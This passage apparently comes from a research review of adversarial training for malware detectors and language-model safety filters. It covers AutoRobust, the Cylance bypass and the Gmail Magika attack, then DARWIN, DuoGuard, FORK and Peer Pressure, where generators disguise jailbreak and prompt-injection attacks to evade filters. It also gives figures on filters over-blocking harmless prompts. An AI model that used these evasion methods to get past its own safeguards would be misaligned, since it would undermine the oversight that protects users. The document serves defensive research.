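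The team then trained one detector on all three attacks. The attacks' success rates fell to 14% for moved code, 13% for replaced instructions and 21% for appended bytes. To test the detector on changes it had not trained on, they adapted an existing attack tool that renames and adds sections of a file and breaks the file's checksum, a number used to verify that the file is intact. About 51% of these attacks got past the trained detector, compared with 77% for the original one.

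Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the held-out test of claim (a) described earlier. Training helped against unfamiliar changes, but attacks using them still succeeded at least twice as often as attacks using familiar ones. The comparison is rough because the tool may be a stronger attack than the other three. The tool also sometimes produced programs that no longer worked, so 51% may overstate the danger.

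Training on the attacks also made the detector miss more unaltered malware. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the original detector caught 96% of it and the one trained on all three attacks caught 91%. Training on larger blocks of appended bytes cut the catch rate to 17% and made the appending attack more successful than before.

### Fifteen rounds against a commercial detector

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues obtained their near-perfect result on a component of a commercial antivirus with a system they call AutoRobust. The component classifies the summary of a sandbox report. The summary has 13 categories of entries, including the files and registry keys a program touched, the commands it ran and the system functions it looked up.

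The researchers ran 26,200 Windows programs for 150 seconds each to collect these reports. About two thirds were malware from three well-known families. A family here is a group of related programs, not an attack family. Safety rules forbade an internet connection, so the researchers chose three families whose malicious behavior appears even without one.

The rules for altering a report follow from what an attacker could do to a compiled program. The generator may add entries in any category, since a program can always do something extra. It may replace entries in every category except system functions, because swapping one function for another could break the malware. It may never remove an entry. If the generator renames a file, it must use the new name throughout the report, so that the program still runs the file it wrote.

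The generator's trial-and-error method is known as reinforcement learning. At each step the generator makes three choices:

- whether to add an entry, replace one, or replace the entry that mattered most to the detector's verdict
- which of the 13 categories to change
- what text to use, such as random characters, an English word or a word common in harmless reports.

The generator earns a reward when the detector's score for "malware" falls. An attempt ends when the detector classifies the report as harmless or the generator reaches its limit on changes. The limits were 1,000 and 2,000 changes, which is generous because an average report has about 1,000 entries. Ten changes were often enough to evade the original detector.

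The researchers trained a new generator from scratch in every round because earlier generators often failed against the retrained detector even when a new one could still evade it. The detector that MalGAN attacked had the same weakness, since it learned to detect the previous generator's output but remained vulnerable to the next generator.

After the last round, the detector classified nearly all of the latest generator's reports correctly, but those reports resembled the ones it had just trained on. The researchers therefore tested the finished detector against a new generator, using reports that neither had been trained on. The table gives the attack success rates, with gradient-based training for comparison.

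| Detector | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| Trained on gradient-based changes | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Trained with AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Gradient-based training, the standard method for images, barely helped. It trains the detector on the changes to its internal numbers that raise its error most, but many of those changes correspond to no report that a program could produce. Attacks that could actually occur therefore still worked.

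AutoRobust also changed what the detector relied on. At first, file names accounted for a disproportionate share of the entries that decided its verdicts. Their share shrank over the rounds, while registry keys and system functions became more important. The shift toward system functions makes sense because they are the only category in which the attacker cannot replace entries. Training seems to have made the detector rely less on some evidence that was easy to fake.

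The paper also offers a limited guarantee. Suppose the attacker receives a reward of 1 for each report that gets through and 0 for each that does not. Its average reward is then its success rate, so if the best possible strategy averages 0.016, the detector withstands that attacker 98.4% of the time. The guarantee applies only to one detector, one list of permitted changes and one limit on their number. It also depends on having found the best possible strategy, and reinforcement learning finds a good strategy without proving that no better one exists. The 0% and 1.6% figures are therefore the success rates of the best attacker the researchers managed to train.

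Real attackers can also remove entries from a report by rewriting their source code or making the malware stay inactive in a sandbox. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did not test the hardened detector against these or any other changes outside their list, so AutoRobust provides no evidence about new attack families.

### A contest with hidden attacks

In most of these experiments, the same people designed the attack and the defence. In the AICS 2019 challenge, the organisers designed the attacks and the contestants built the defences. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, ran it for a workshop on artificial intelligence and cyber security. Contestants received 12,536 unaltered, correctly labelled samples of Windows malware and had to sort 3,133 test samples into five types, such as worms and trojans. The organisers had altered some of the test samples but did not disclose which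 ones or how. They also replaced the names of the 106,428 features with numbers, so contestants could not work out which changes would leave a real program working.

The winners were the same four researchers whose survey of the arms race was used earlier as evidence for claim (a). *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018), their first account, dates from before the organisers released the answers. It reports how many samples the team assigned to each type, but not how many of those assignments were correct. The team could not list the attacker's options, so it trained ten neural networks on small changes to the features, whether or not a working program could have produced them, and combined the networks' votes.

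The organisers scored entries out of 100, giving the five types equal weight. More than 300 participants tried to download the data. The winning entry scored 88.3 on unaltered samples and 63.0 on altered ones, for a combined score of 73.6.

After the organisers released the answers, Li and colleagues compared a similar system of five networks with an undefended network. The undefended network classified 63.5% of altered samples correctly and the defended system 76.0%, which is about a third fewer errors. Both were right on about 96% of unaltered samples. The team had the answers by then but still did not know which attacks the organisers had used, so the comparison was only partly blind.

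After about ten passes through the training data, the detector's loss on altered test samples began to rise sharply. Its loss on unaltered samples hardly changed until nearly 100 passes, so a developer who monitored only those would have missed the earlier rise. The researchers conclude that the network was memorising the changes produced by its own generator.

The same researchers had more success on a collection of Android apps, where they knew what changes the attacker could make. Their full system averaged 98.5% accuracy against attackers who had partial knowledge of the defence, and 89.1% against attackers who knew everything about it. They attribute the gap between 98.5% and 76.0% to the defender's knowledge of the attack. That explanation is plausible, but the Android task also used different data and had only two categories, harmful and harmless, so the gap does not show how much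 that knowledge helped.

The contest was easier for defenders than a real attack in one important way, because the organisers did not know what defence the winners would use and so could not design an adaptive attack against it. It was also harder, because an antivirus maker, unlike the contestants, knows what its features mean and can rule out many impossible changes.

### New searches and new kinds of change

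Claim (a) is about new attack families, but the worst failures in these experiments involved familiar ones. MalGAN and the five search methods defeated hardened detectors with new combinations of a kind of change the defender already knew about. AutoRobust shows that a defender can largely fix this by training against a new attacker in every round, at least when the possible changes can be listed. A detector that fails against a new search may therefore only have been poorly trained.

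The evidence on new kinds of change is thinner and less extreme. In the byte experiment, training cut the success rate of unfamiliar attacks from 77% to 51%. That is close to the row of the ten-family example where uncovered families succeed 50% of the time, and far from the hopeful row at 5%. The contest gives similar evidence, although its organisers did not disclose how much their changes resembled those the winners had trained on. Claim (a) therefore holds in a moderate form in these tests, since training carries over to new kinds of change but many attacks still work.

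None of these teams combined the two strongest designs: training a detector over many rounds against new attackers, as AutoRobust does, and then testing it against a kind of change deliberately kept out of training. So it remains unclear whether more thorough training against known changes also improves protection against unknown ones.

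## Malware detectors in use

A detector in use has to classify malware that its developer did not generate, much of it written after training ended. Researchers can simulate this by training a detector on older files and testing it on newer ones. Detectors usually score much worse on such tests than on ordinary ones.

### Testing on later malware

In an ordinary test, researchers pool files from several years and assign each one at random to training or testing. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) shows why this overstates how well a detector will perform after release. A random split puts members of nearly every family of related malware in the training data, so the detector only has to recognise relatives of programs in that data. After release, it must also detect families that did not exist during training.

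The researchers measured the effect on two well-known Android detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches a large share of the malware and a large share of its alarms are correct. With random splits, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Averaged over those 24 months, DREBIN caught 48% of the malware and MaMaDroid 20%.

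The proportion of malware in a test also affects the results. MaMaDroid's developers reported an F1 score of up to 0.99 from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware, whereas estimates for Android apps in general range from 6% to 19%. With so few harmless apps in a test, nearly all of a detector's alarms are correct. Tests can also mislead when the malware and the harmless apps date from different years, because the detector may learn only to tell old apps from new ones.

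Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require a test to use only apps newer than the training data, to take malicious and benign apps from the same period, and to keep malware at a realistic proportion. MaMaDroid had the highest published score, but under these rules a third detector, based on deep learning, came first with 0.64.

### Retraining every month

A developer can slow the decline by retraining the detector on recent apps, but someone has to label those apps first. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 files a day by hand. They compared monthly retraining on different numbers of labelled apps, choosing the apps the detector was least certain about. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the two years.

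| Share of new apps labelled | Total labelled | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, about 30 a month, gave DREBIN more than half the benefit of labelling them all. But even full labelling did not restore the 0.91 it had scored with random splits, presumably because each month there were new apps unlike the earlier ones. The researchers also tried quarantining apps whose classification was uncertain. This raised DREBIN's score to 0.72 without any labelling, but it left 10,283 apps for someone to inspect and slightly lowered MaMaDroid's score.

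In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) reported that the F1 score of a detector trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. A detector that they never updated missed an average of 38% of the malware in a collection spanning seven years. They then tried retraining every month on the 200 apps, out of roughly 4,000, whose classification was least certain. The detector missed 14% of the next month's malware with the best earlier method of this kind and 9% with their own method, which also blocked fewer harmless apps.

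Their method trains a neural network to give similar internal numbers to all malware, very similar numbers to malware of the same family, and quite different numbers to harmless apps. A new family should then resemble other malware more than harmless apps. In one illustration, an earlier technique placed about half the apps of an unfamiliar family in or near the harmless group, while the new one placed them with the malware. The method was also better at picking out unfamiliar families for labelling, so the detector recovered faster when one spread.

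On apps from July 2020 to December 2021, however, the same method missed about 28% of the malware, even with 200 labels a month. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, found that these results were still too favourable. In a typical month, 10% to 40% of the older collection's test apps had features identical to those of an app in the training data. In a rerun of the experiment, removing such apps from the test raised the share of malware missed from 10% to 14% in the older collection and from 29% to 43% in the newer one. Liu and colleagues argue that signatures or similar tools would probably catch the familiar malware anyway, so a learned detector is useful mainly for the rest. But a detector in use encounters both familiar and unfamiliar malware, so the lower miss rates are closer to what a user would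 experience.

Retraining may also go less smoothly in practice than in these simulations. Chen and colleagues used verdicts that antivirus products had reached by the time of the study, whereas an analyst would have to judge each app within the month. Raff and Nicholas note that antivirus verdicts on a file can change for several months before settling. Developers may be able to retrain less often. Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*, kept older detectors useful while retraining them only when a check showed that incoming apps had changed.

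### Files that every product missed

The decline was much smaller in *EMBER2024*, the collection of 3.2 million files, which were gathered over 64 weeks. A detector trained on files from the first 52 weeks caught 94.5% of the malware from the last 12, at a false positive rate of 1%. *EMBER2024* concludes that a few weeks of change do little harm. Twelve weeks is a short time, however. Near-copies were also removed only within each week, so many test files may closely resemble files from the training period.

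Malware that no antivirus product flagged at first was much harder for the detector to catch. The files come from VirusTotal, a website that scans each uploaded file with about 70 antivirus products. All of the products initially passed 6,315 malicious files, but at least five unrelated products flagged each of them in a new scan a month or more later. The researchers mixed these files with 303,000 harmless ones and measured what share of the detector's alarms were correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. The detector scored 0.57 out of 1. It scored 0.90 when they repeated the test with 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data.

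New malware was therefore not always hard to detect. Claim (a) concerns new kinds of disguise, and the number of new malware families is a poor measure of those, because a new family may use familiar disguises. The detector did far worse on the evasive files, even though they came from all 64 weeks and many were no newer than the training data. Its low score on them partly reflects how the researchers chose the files, since malware that has fooled other detectors will tend to look difficult.

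### What real attackers do

Most of the laboratory attacks relied on gradients or on trained generators. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that criminals use gradients too. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, and found no evidence of this. They then obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, most of them unlike anything in its training data. They examined a small subset of the remaining pages and found tricks that security specialists have known for decades.

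In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field.

This evidence comes from phishing, and malware authors may behave differently. The sample contains only pages that left a detector uncertain, so it excludes any that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove that real attackers avoid gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks (2023)* adds that academics carried out some supposedly real-world attacks, including some on products in use, without malicious purpose.

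Raff and Nicholas describe a four-year Google study of malicious websites. Over that time, malware increasingly relied on tricking users and tried to hide where it came from. Attackers soon stopped using most of the known software flaws they had exploited.

A generator that searches only for the change that most increases a detector's error may therefore train the detector against attacks that few criminals use. But criminals may prefer simple tricks only because those still work. If detectors learned to stop these tricks, some criminals would probably turn to more elaborate methods.

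### One weakness in a commercial product

In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber studied a Cylance antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. They found that the detector gave too much weight to certain text from a popular harmless program. Adding this text to the end of a malicious file was often enough to get the file past the detector.

The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives the bypass's reported success rate as about 85% of the malicious files tested. Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. According to Skylight's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the bypass worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019. SC Media reported that Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal".

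Whichever figure is right, the same addition worked on many unrelated programs, so an attacker did not need a new search for each file. As in the ten-family example, an attacker who knew about the addition would have had a success rate far above the product's average error rate.

Skylight published its findings on July 18, and by July 21 Cylance had automatically sent customers a fix. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published method but doubted that they would stop all similar ones, because the remaining features probably left enough room for tampering. It based that judgment largely on attacks in other fields, such as facial recognition, and knew of no public evidence about files.

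### Testing in private

The AutoRobust experiment showed that antivirus makers can test thoroughly before release, but claim (b) still applies to them because they do not know which disguises attackers will invent later. Attackers have an easier task because the detector already exists and they can often obtain a copy.

Anyone can buy an antivirus product that runs on their own computer. An attacker can install it on an isolated machine, test versions of a malicious program until one passes, and release only that one. The maker never sees the failed versions and can't lock the attacker out after a few of them, so it matters little if the attacker needs fifty attempts.

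An attacker may need a copy of only one component to get past a malware detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how Gmail checks attachments. Gmail first looks for known signatures. A model called Magika then helps identify the file type so that Gmail can send the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. Google had published Magika, and Gmail used an identical version. The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, could therefore work out offline which bytes would make Magika misidentify a file. They did this by adapting a search method for finding language-model jailbreaks.

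Changing 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, the team confirmed that malware altered this way could get through the whole system. Google then deployed a hardened model. An attacker with large resources could mislead the new model 20% of the time by changing 50 bytes. The defence relies on keeping some details secret, so attackers have to practise on a substitute or probe Gmail itself. Google found this serious weakness by attacking its own product, but only after the product was in use.

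The Cylance and Gmail cases show that private testing works. But researchers discovered both weaknesses, so the cases don't show how many malware authors test this way.

An operator can make such testing harder by keeping the detector on its own servers. Facebook does this with its spam detector, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe as a series of layers that respond only after a delay. A spammer must get past every layer and cannot easily tell which change helped. Many language-model filters have the same protection.

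### Evasion and ordinary change

A detector's scores decline after release partly because software changes for ordinary reasons. Raff and Nicholas point out that harmless programs change as Windows, compilers and popular libraries do. Malware changes for the same reasons, and faster, because its authors also try to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues add that malware authors give their programs new functions and invent new kinds of malware. A detector may therefore miss a program whose author never tried to evade it.

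In the time-ordered test, DREBIN missed about half the malware but wrongly flagged only about 1.5% of the harmless apps. Changes in harmless software therefore directly caused few of the errors, and most involved malware that differed from the training examples. These counts don't show why it differed. Even the evasive files in *EMBER2024* don't settle this, since a file may get past 70 products because its author tested it against them or because it is unusual.

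Experiments can isolate the cause of a drop in detection. AutoRobust's altered reports differed from the originals only in their disguise, so the disguise must explain any drop. Experimenters also know which files are malicious, whereas field researchers mostly rely on antivirus products to identify them. *EMBER2024* labels a file harmless if no product flags it in the later scan. If every product still misses a piece of malware in that scan, a detector that also misses it is scored as correct.

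Field data can include attacks that no experimenter thought of, and they give some idea of which tricks people actually use. But the Android and *EMBER2024* studies followed detectors that had no adversarial training, so they cannot show whether such training slows the decline. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of a detector on the same files, harden one against generated attacks, and test both on several years of later malware.

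## Experiments that train filters on generated attacks

Experiments on language-model filters include adversarial training, which the field studies of malware lacked. Because these experiments do not cover years of later attacks, researchers have to find substitutes for attacks that do not exist yet.

### Attacks written by people

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, relied on people to find the attacks. Their filter screened the output of a program that received three sentences of a short story and wrote a fourth. The filter had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury. They chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them and a small model can learn the task.

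The researchers trained the first version of the filter on about 166,000 labelled passages based on fan fiction, then collected attacks in three batches and retrained the filter after each. For the first batch, contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the filter scored as safe. GPT-3, a language model, then paraphrased these passages to produce the second batch. For the third, the contractors had software that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements.

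Contractors working by hand took an average of 20 minutes to find a successful attack on the original filter and 44 minutes on the final one. With the software, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26. Unlike a success rate, these times measure the attacker's effort directly. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown no improvement, because both versions missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries in unaltered stories.

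The doubling mostly applies to familiar attacks, because the testers used the same software that had produced the last training batch. Some protection did carry over to unfamiliar attacks, since the filter trained only on the hand-written batch took longer to beat with the software than the original filter did. But when Ziegler and colleagues attacked the filter themselves, they found worse failures than the contractors had, in which the text stated injuries outright. This was partly because they tried different ideas.

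The researchers also set a very strict threshold, at which the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This did little harm here because the program could write another sentence. Raters judged the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot, however, cannot replace a user's blocked question with a different one.

### Automating the attacker

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, but failed. Training one requires an automatic way to tell whether a passage that got past the filter describes an injury. Even people disagreed about this. Labellers found an injury in only 46% of the hand-written training passages. The researchers instead rewarded the model for passages on which two differently trained filters disagreed. The resulting passages had little variety, and often they were harmless but one filter had wrongly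 flagged them.

Malware researchers also have to check that an altered program still works, but they can do this by running it. Checking altered text requires judging whether it still means the same thing, and later experiments mostly use language models for this.

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator and a filter called DuoGuard against each other. For each labelled example, the generator writes eight new versions in a chosen language. It follows separate instructions for harmful and harmless text, which are meant to ensure that each version keeps its label. The researchers add the versions that the filter misclassifies to the training data and retrain the filter from scratch. They also train the generator to favour versions that fooled the filter over those that did not.

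They describe this contest as a minimax game in which the generator pays a penalty for departing from the way it wrote at the start. Against a fixed filter, the generator's best reply is

$$p(\tilde{x}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{x})\left(\frac{1}{q(\tilde{x})}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the original generator writes the text $\tilde{x}$, $q(\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the filter assigns to the correct label, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 1, a text's weight doubles when the filter gives the correct label a probability of 50%, and increases 100-fold when that probability is 1%. The generator therefore produces more of the texts that the filter gets wrong.

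Deng and colleagues prove that, for a suitable $\beta$, these alternating updates converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes idealised players that find their best reply every time. If the original generator would never write a certain kind of text, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is zero for that text, and multiplying it by 100 still gives zero. The equilibrium therefore covers only attacks that the generator could already produce, much as the original minimax formula covers only changes in $S$.

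DuoGuard's average F1 score in English across six fixed benchmarks was 74.9 out of 100, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, a filter about sixteen times its size. Most of the gain from generated data came in the first round, and scores had levelled off by the second. Scores improved most in Spanish and German. English made up 81% of the original examples but only 13% of those generated in the first round, so much of the gain probably came from better coverage of other languages.

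A fixed benchmark does not measure how a filter performs against an attacker who reacts to it. Qi and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, an openly released filter, on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. It flagged 98.2% of the requests as written. The generator in their DARWIN system had up to 60 tries to disguise each request. It got a disguised version past the filter 99.7% of the time and needed 2.7 tries on average.

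### DARWIN's training loop

Qi and colleagues started from Qwen3Guard and trained it for 20 rounds. Each round used 500 prompts, made up of 250 disguised prompts (25 harmful and 225 harmless) and their plain versions. Over all 20 rounds, the filter trained on only 500 disguised harmful prompts.

The generator gets up to 20 attempts to disguise each prompt. A separate language model then compares the result with the original and discards it if the task or the correct label has changed.

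Meanwhile, the generator's collection of disguises grows from 50 to 200. A new disguise is added only if it differs enough from the existing ones and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small language model used for testing. The generator also chooses each disguise based on which ones have worked before, so its choices gradually adapt to the current filter.

The training loss has two parts:

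$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(G_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(G_\theta(x),\, y\right)\right]$$

The filter is $G_\theta$, $x$ is the plain prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is its disguised version and $y$ is the correct label for both. The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the filter gives the correct label. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1, so both parts count equally.

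Suppose the filter gives the correct label a probability of 90% for a plain prompt and 10% for its disguised version. The plain prompt adds about 0.11 to the loss and the disguised one about 2.30, so training mostly improves the filter on the disguised prompt. If this made the filter worse at plain prompts, the second part of the loss would grow, and training would counteract the decline.

The disguised prompt $\tilde{x}$ replaces the worst allowed change in the minimax formula. It only roughly approximates that change, because the generator stops at the first disguise that works and does not search for the one that misleads the filter most.

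### Disguising harmless prompts too

Nine out of ten prompts in each round are harmless, and half of those are disguised so that the filter doesn't learn to treat an odd format as a sign of harm. Such a filter would block honest users who, for example, put their question inside code.

Qi and colleagues measured the effect by removing harmless prompts from the training data in two steps. The table shows the percentage of harmless test prompts that each version of the filter let through. PIQA contains questions about everyday physical tasks, and JBB-Benign contains harmless requests on sensitive topics.

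| Harmless prompts in training | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and disguised | 98.8 | 80.0 |
| Plain only | 81.5 | 59.0 |
| None | 58.2 | 25.0 |

Without the disguised harmless prompts, the filter blocked more than a sixth of ordinary household questions. Both reduced versions also caught more harmful prompts than the full version, so a developer who tested only on attacks would have mistaken them for improvements.

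A second experiment supports the same remedy. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trained jailbreak filters against generators that earned no reward for disguising harmless prompts as attacks, so the researchers took harmless examples from an existing collection of prompts that resemble jailbreaks. When they used ordinary harmless prompts instead, the filter blocked more and more harmless requests as it learned to catch more attacks.

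With the jailbreak-like examples, refusals of safe prompts rose only slightly, from 3.5% before the contest to 3.8% after it. These figures come from XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The model behind the filter refused 2.1% of them with no filter.

These rates may still be too high for a large service. DARWIN's filter blocks a fifth of the JBB-Benign requests and 1.2% of the PIQA questions. On 10 million harmless exchanges a day, a rate of 1.2% would mean 120,000 wrongful blocks, compared with 5,000 at the rate Anthropic reported for its newer system. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured real traffic, whereas PIQA is a set of test questions. Still, Qi and colleagues describe their average pass rate on six ordinary benchmarks only as "nearly 100%", which is not precise enough for an operator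 to judge whether the filter is usable.

### Attacking the current filter in every round

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that a filter catches, or 100% minus its false negative rate. DARWIN's filter averaged 95.0% recall over nine benchmarks, up from 84.7% for the Qwen3Guard model it started from. Qi and colleagues trained four other versions with the same budget and number of examples to find out which parts of the loop mattered.

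| Source of the training attacks | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Fixed attack set, made once by the final generator | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, from a fixed collection of 100 disguises | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, from a fixed collection of 200 disguises | 92.5% |
| Growing collection, without feedback from the current filter | 91.7% |
| Full DARWIN | 95.0% |

The fixed attack set already drew on all 200 disguises. Using the same 200 to attack the current filter in every round raised recall from 89.6% to 92.5%. Lucas and colleagues found something similar with malware, where training attacks had to be aimed at the detector to help much. Without feedback from the current filter, a growing collection of disguises did slightly worse than having all 200 from the start. With feedback, the growing collection raised recall to 95.0%, so the filter missed about half as many harmful prompts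 as it did after training on the fixed set (5.0% compared with 10.4%).

The benchmark prompts were not written to beat this filter, so they do not show how well it resists an attacker who adapts to it. To test this, Qi and colleagues saved the generator and the filter at seven stages and ran every generator against every filter, again with up to 60 tries per request. The generator from the stage with 150 disguises beat the filter from the stage with 50 disguises 84% of the time. Later filters resisted earlier generators better, so learning new attacks had not erased the protection against old ones.

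A filter can catch the great majority of individual attempts and still lose to a generator that gets many tries. If the tries were independent, a success rate of only about 3% per try would give the generator an 84% chance of succeeding within 60 tries. But the generator learns from its failures, so later tries should do better than earlier ones. The test supports claim (c), that the contest continues after release, at least for a filter that its operator never updates.

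### Attack families kept out of training

To test claim (a), which concerns how far training protects against new attack families, Qi and colleagues excluded some families from both the generator's collection and the filter's training. They applied 30 disguises from these families to 100 harmful requests, kept only the prompts that preserved the original request, and gave the same prompts to filters from different stages.

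The early filter let through 54% of these prompts, and the fully trained one 26%. A filter trained with a fixed pool of 50 disguises let through 49%, and one trained with a growing collection but without feedback let through 38%. More rounds against the same 50 disguises therefore barely helped the filter block unfamiliar families, while varied attacks aimed at the current filter helped a good deal.

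Training more than halved the success rate of attacks that the filter had not been trained on, which would not happen if the filter had only memorised its generator's disguises. The resulting 26% success rate is about midway between the two outcomes in the ten-family example, where attacks from uncovered families succeeded either 50% or 5% of the time. The improvement is also larger than in the malware experiment on raw bytes, where training cut the success rate of unfamiliar attacks from 77% to 51%.

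The two experiments differ too much for this to show that filters generalise better than malware detectors, but there is a plausible reason why they might. DARWIN's filter is itself a language model with 8 billion parameters, so it may be able to recognise a request in a disguise that it did not see in training. It would then compute similar internal numbers for the plain and disguised versions, which is the condition Dai and colleagues' theorem needs to give a useful guarantee.

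At a success rate of 26%, about one unfamiliar attack in four still gets through on a single try. If an operator closes an account after five blocked attempts, and the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of getting an attack through before the account is closed falls only from 98% at the early stage to 78% at the final one. The 26% figure is also an average over 30 disguises, and an attacker who moves second can choose the ones that work best.

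The test was also easier for the filter than a real attack, because the researchers generated the prompts once and did not adapt them to any filter. The generator in the cross-stage test, by contrast, had 60 tries and reacted to every failure. An adaptive attacker using the same excluded families would presumably succeed more than 26% of the time.

Qi and colleagues also chose the excluded families themselves. They separated families by how the attacks worked rather than how they were worded, and used both software and manual review to remove near-copies. But where one family ends and another begins is a matter of judgment, and a filter may treat a disguise that looks new to a researcher like one it was trained on. The AICS malware contest was stricter because the organisers hid the attacks from the teams that built the defences.

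The researchers also cannot guarantee that the filter had never been trained on these families. They excluded them from their own training, but Qwen3Guard's developer had already trained it before then. Every excluded family was also already known, which is the limit that claim (b) describes.

### When further rounds stop helping

Qi and colleagues stopped at 200 disguises, so it is unclear how much further the 26% would have fallen. Another experiment, in *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), quickly reached a limit. It trained a filter for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by changing a bank payment. The filter approves or rejects each action before the agent carries it out. The attacker slips in instructions that the user never gave (prompt injection) and can read the filter's explanation of each rejection.

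In FORK, the attacker and the filter each have a collection of written rules. A language model revises these rules after examining which attacks succeeded and which harmless tasks failed, and no model's weights change. The two sides took turns updating their rules, four times each, using 65 pairs of tasks. Each pair combined a harmful goal with a harmless one in the same setting, so that the filter could not tell them apart by topic alone.

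Man and colleagues then ran every version of the attacker against every version of the filter, with five tries per task. The attackers' average success rate was 51.0% against the original filter, 36.5% after the filter's first update and 32.7% after its second. For the remaining updates it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The levelling-off cannot be due to stronger opponents, because every version of the filter faced the same attackers. The last two updates did not help, and the researchers chose the filter from the second update for their other tests.

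Each of the attackers' later updates raised their success rate against the current filter by 1.6 to 4.7 points. With 65 pairs, that is only one to three more successes per update, too few to show a steady trend.

These figures come from the training tasks, but the success rate was similar on new ones. A different language model, attacking the same filter in published scenarios not used in training, succeeded 31.1% of the time. The rate depends partly on the model that applies the rules. It fell to 22.1% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the smaller model used in training.

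Training contributed less to security than the headline result suggests. Averaged over three agents, FORK with Sonnet 4.5 cut attack success from 78.4% to 14.1%, but the 78.4% was measured with no filter at all. Man and colleagues also tested a filter that had no learned rules and gave the same message for every rejection. Attacks on it succeeded 30.3% of the time with the smaller model and 22.8% with Sonnet 4.5, almost the same as after training.

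Training improved the agent's ability to finish harmless tasks while under attack. With the smaller model, completion rose from 58.6% under the silent, untrained filter to 68.4% under the trained one. With Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. An untrained filter that explained its rejections helped attackers, who succeeded 39.3% of the time with the smaller model. Training removed most of that added risk and kept the benefit of explaining.

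This result does not establish a general ceiling, because Man and colleagues trained each version only once, and written rules may reach their limit sooner than changes to a model's weights. FORK's 33% to 38% also cannot be compared directly with DARWIN's 26%, because FORK's attackers had five tries and could react, while DARWIN's excluded attacks were fixed prompts.

### Changing the attacker for the test

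If the generator that trained a filter also tests it, a low attack success rate may show only that the filter has learned the patterns in that generator's attacks. AutoRobust addressed this problem in malware by training a new generator against the finished detector. The jailbreak experiment in *Peer Pressure* gives an idea of how much the choice of attacker matters for filters.

Pahwa and colleagues designed their method mainly for finding security flaws in code, but also applied it to jailbreaks. They trained four generators and four filters at once, all variants of the same model. Every 50 rounds they replaced the weakest variant with an altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. The variety is meant to keep training from settling into a single trick and its countermeasure.

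A generator earned a reward only if its prompt led the target model to give a harmful answer to the original request. The reward was roughly one minus the filters' average confidence that the prompt should be blocked. An effective prompt would earn about 0.1 if that average was 90%, and about 0.8 if it was 20%. The reward therefore rose as the generator got closer to fooling the filters, even before it fully fooled one.

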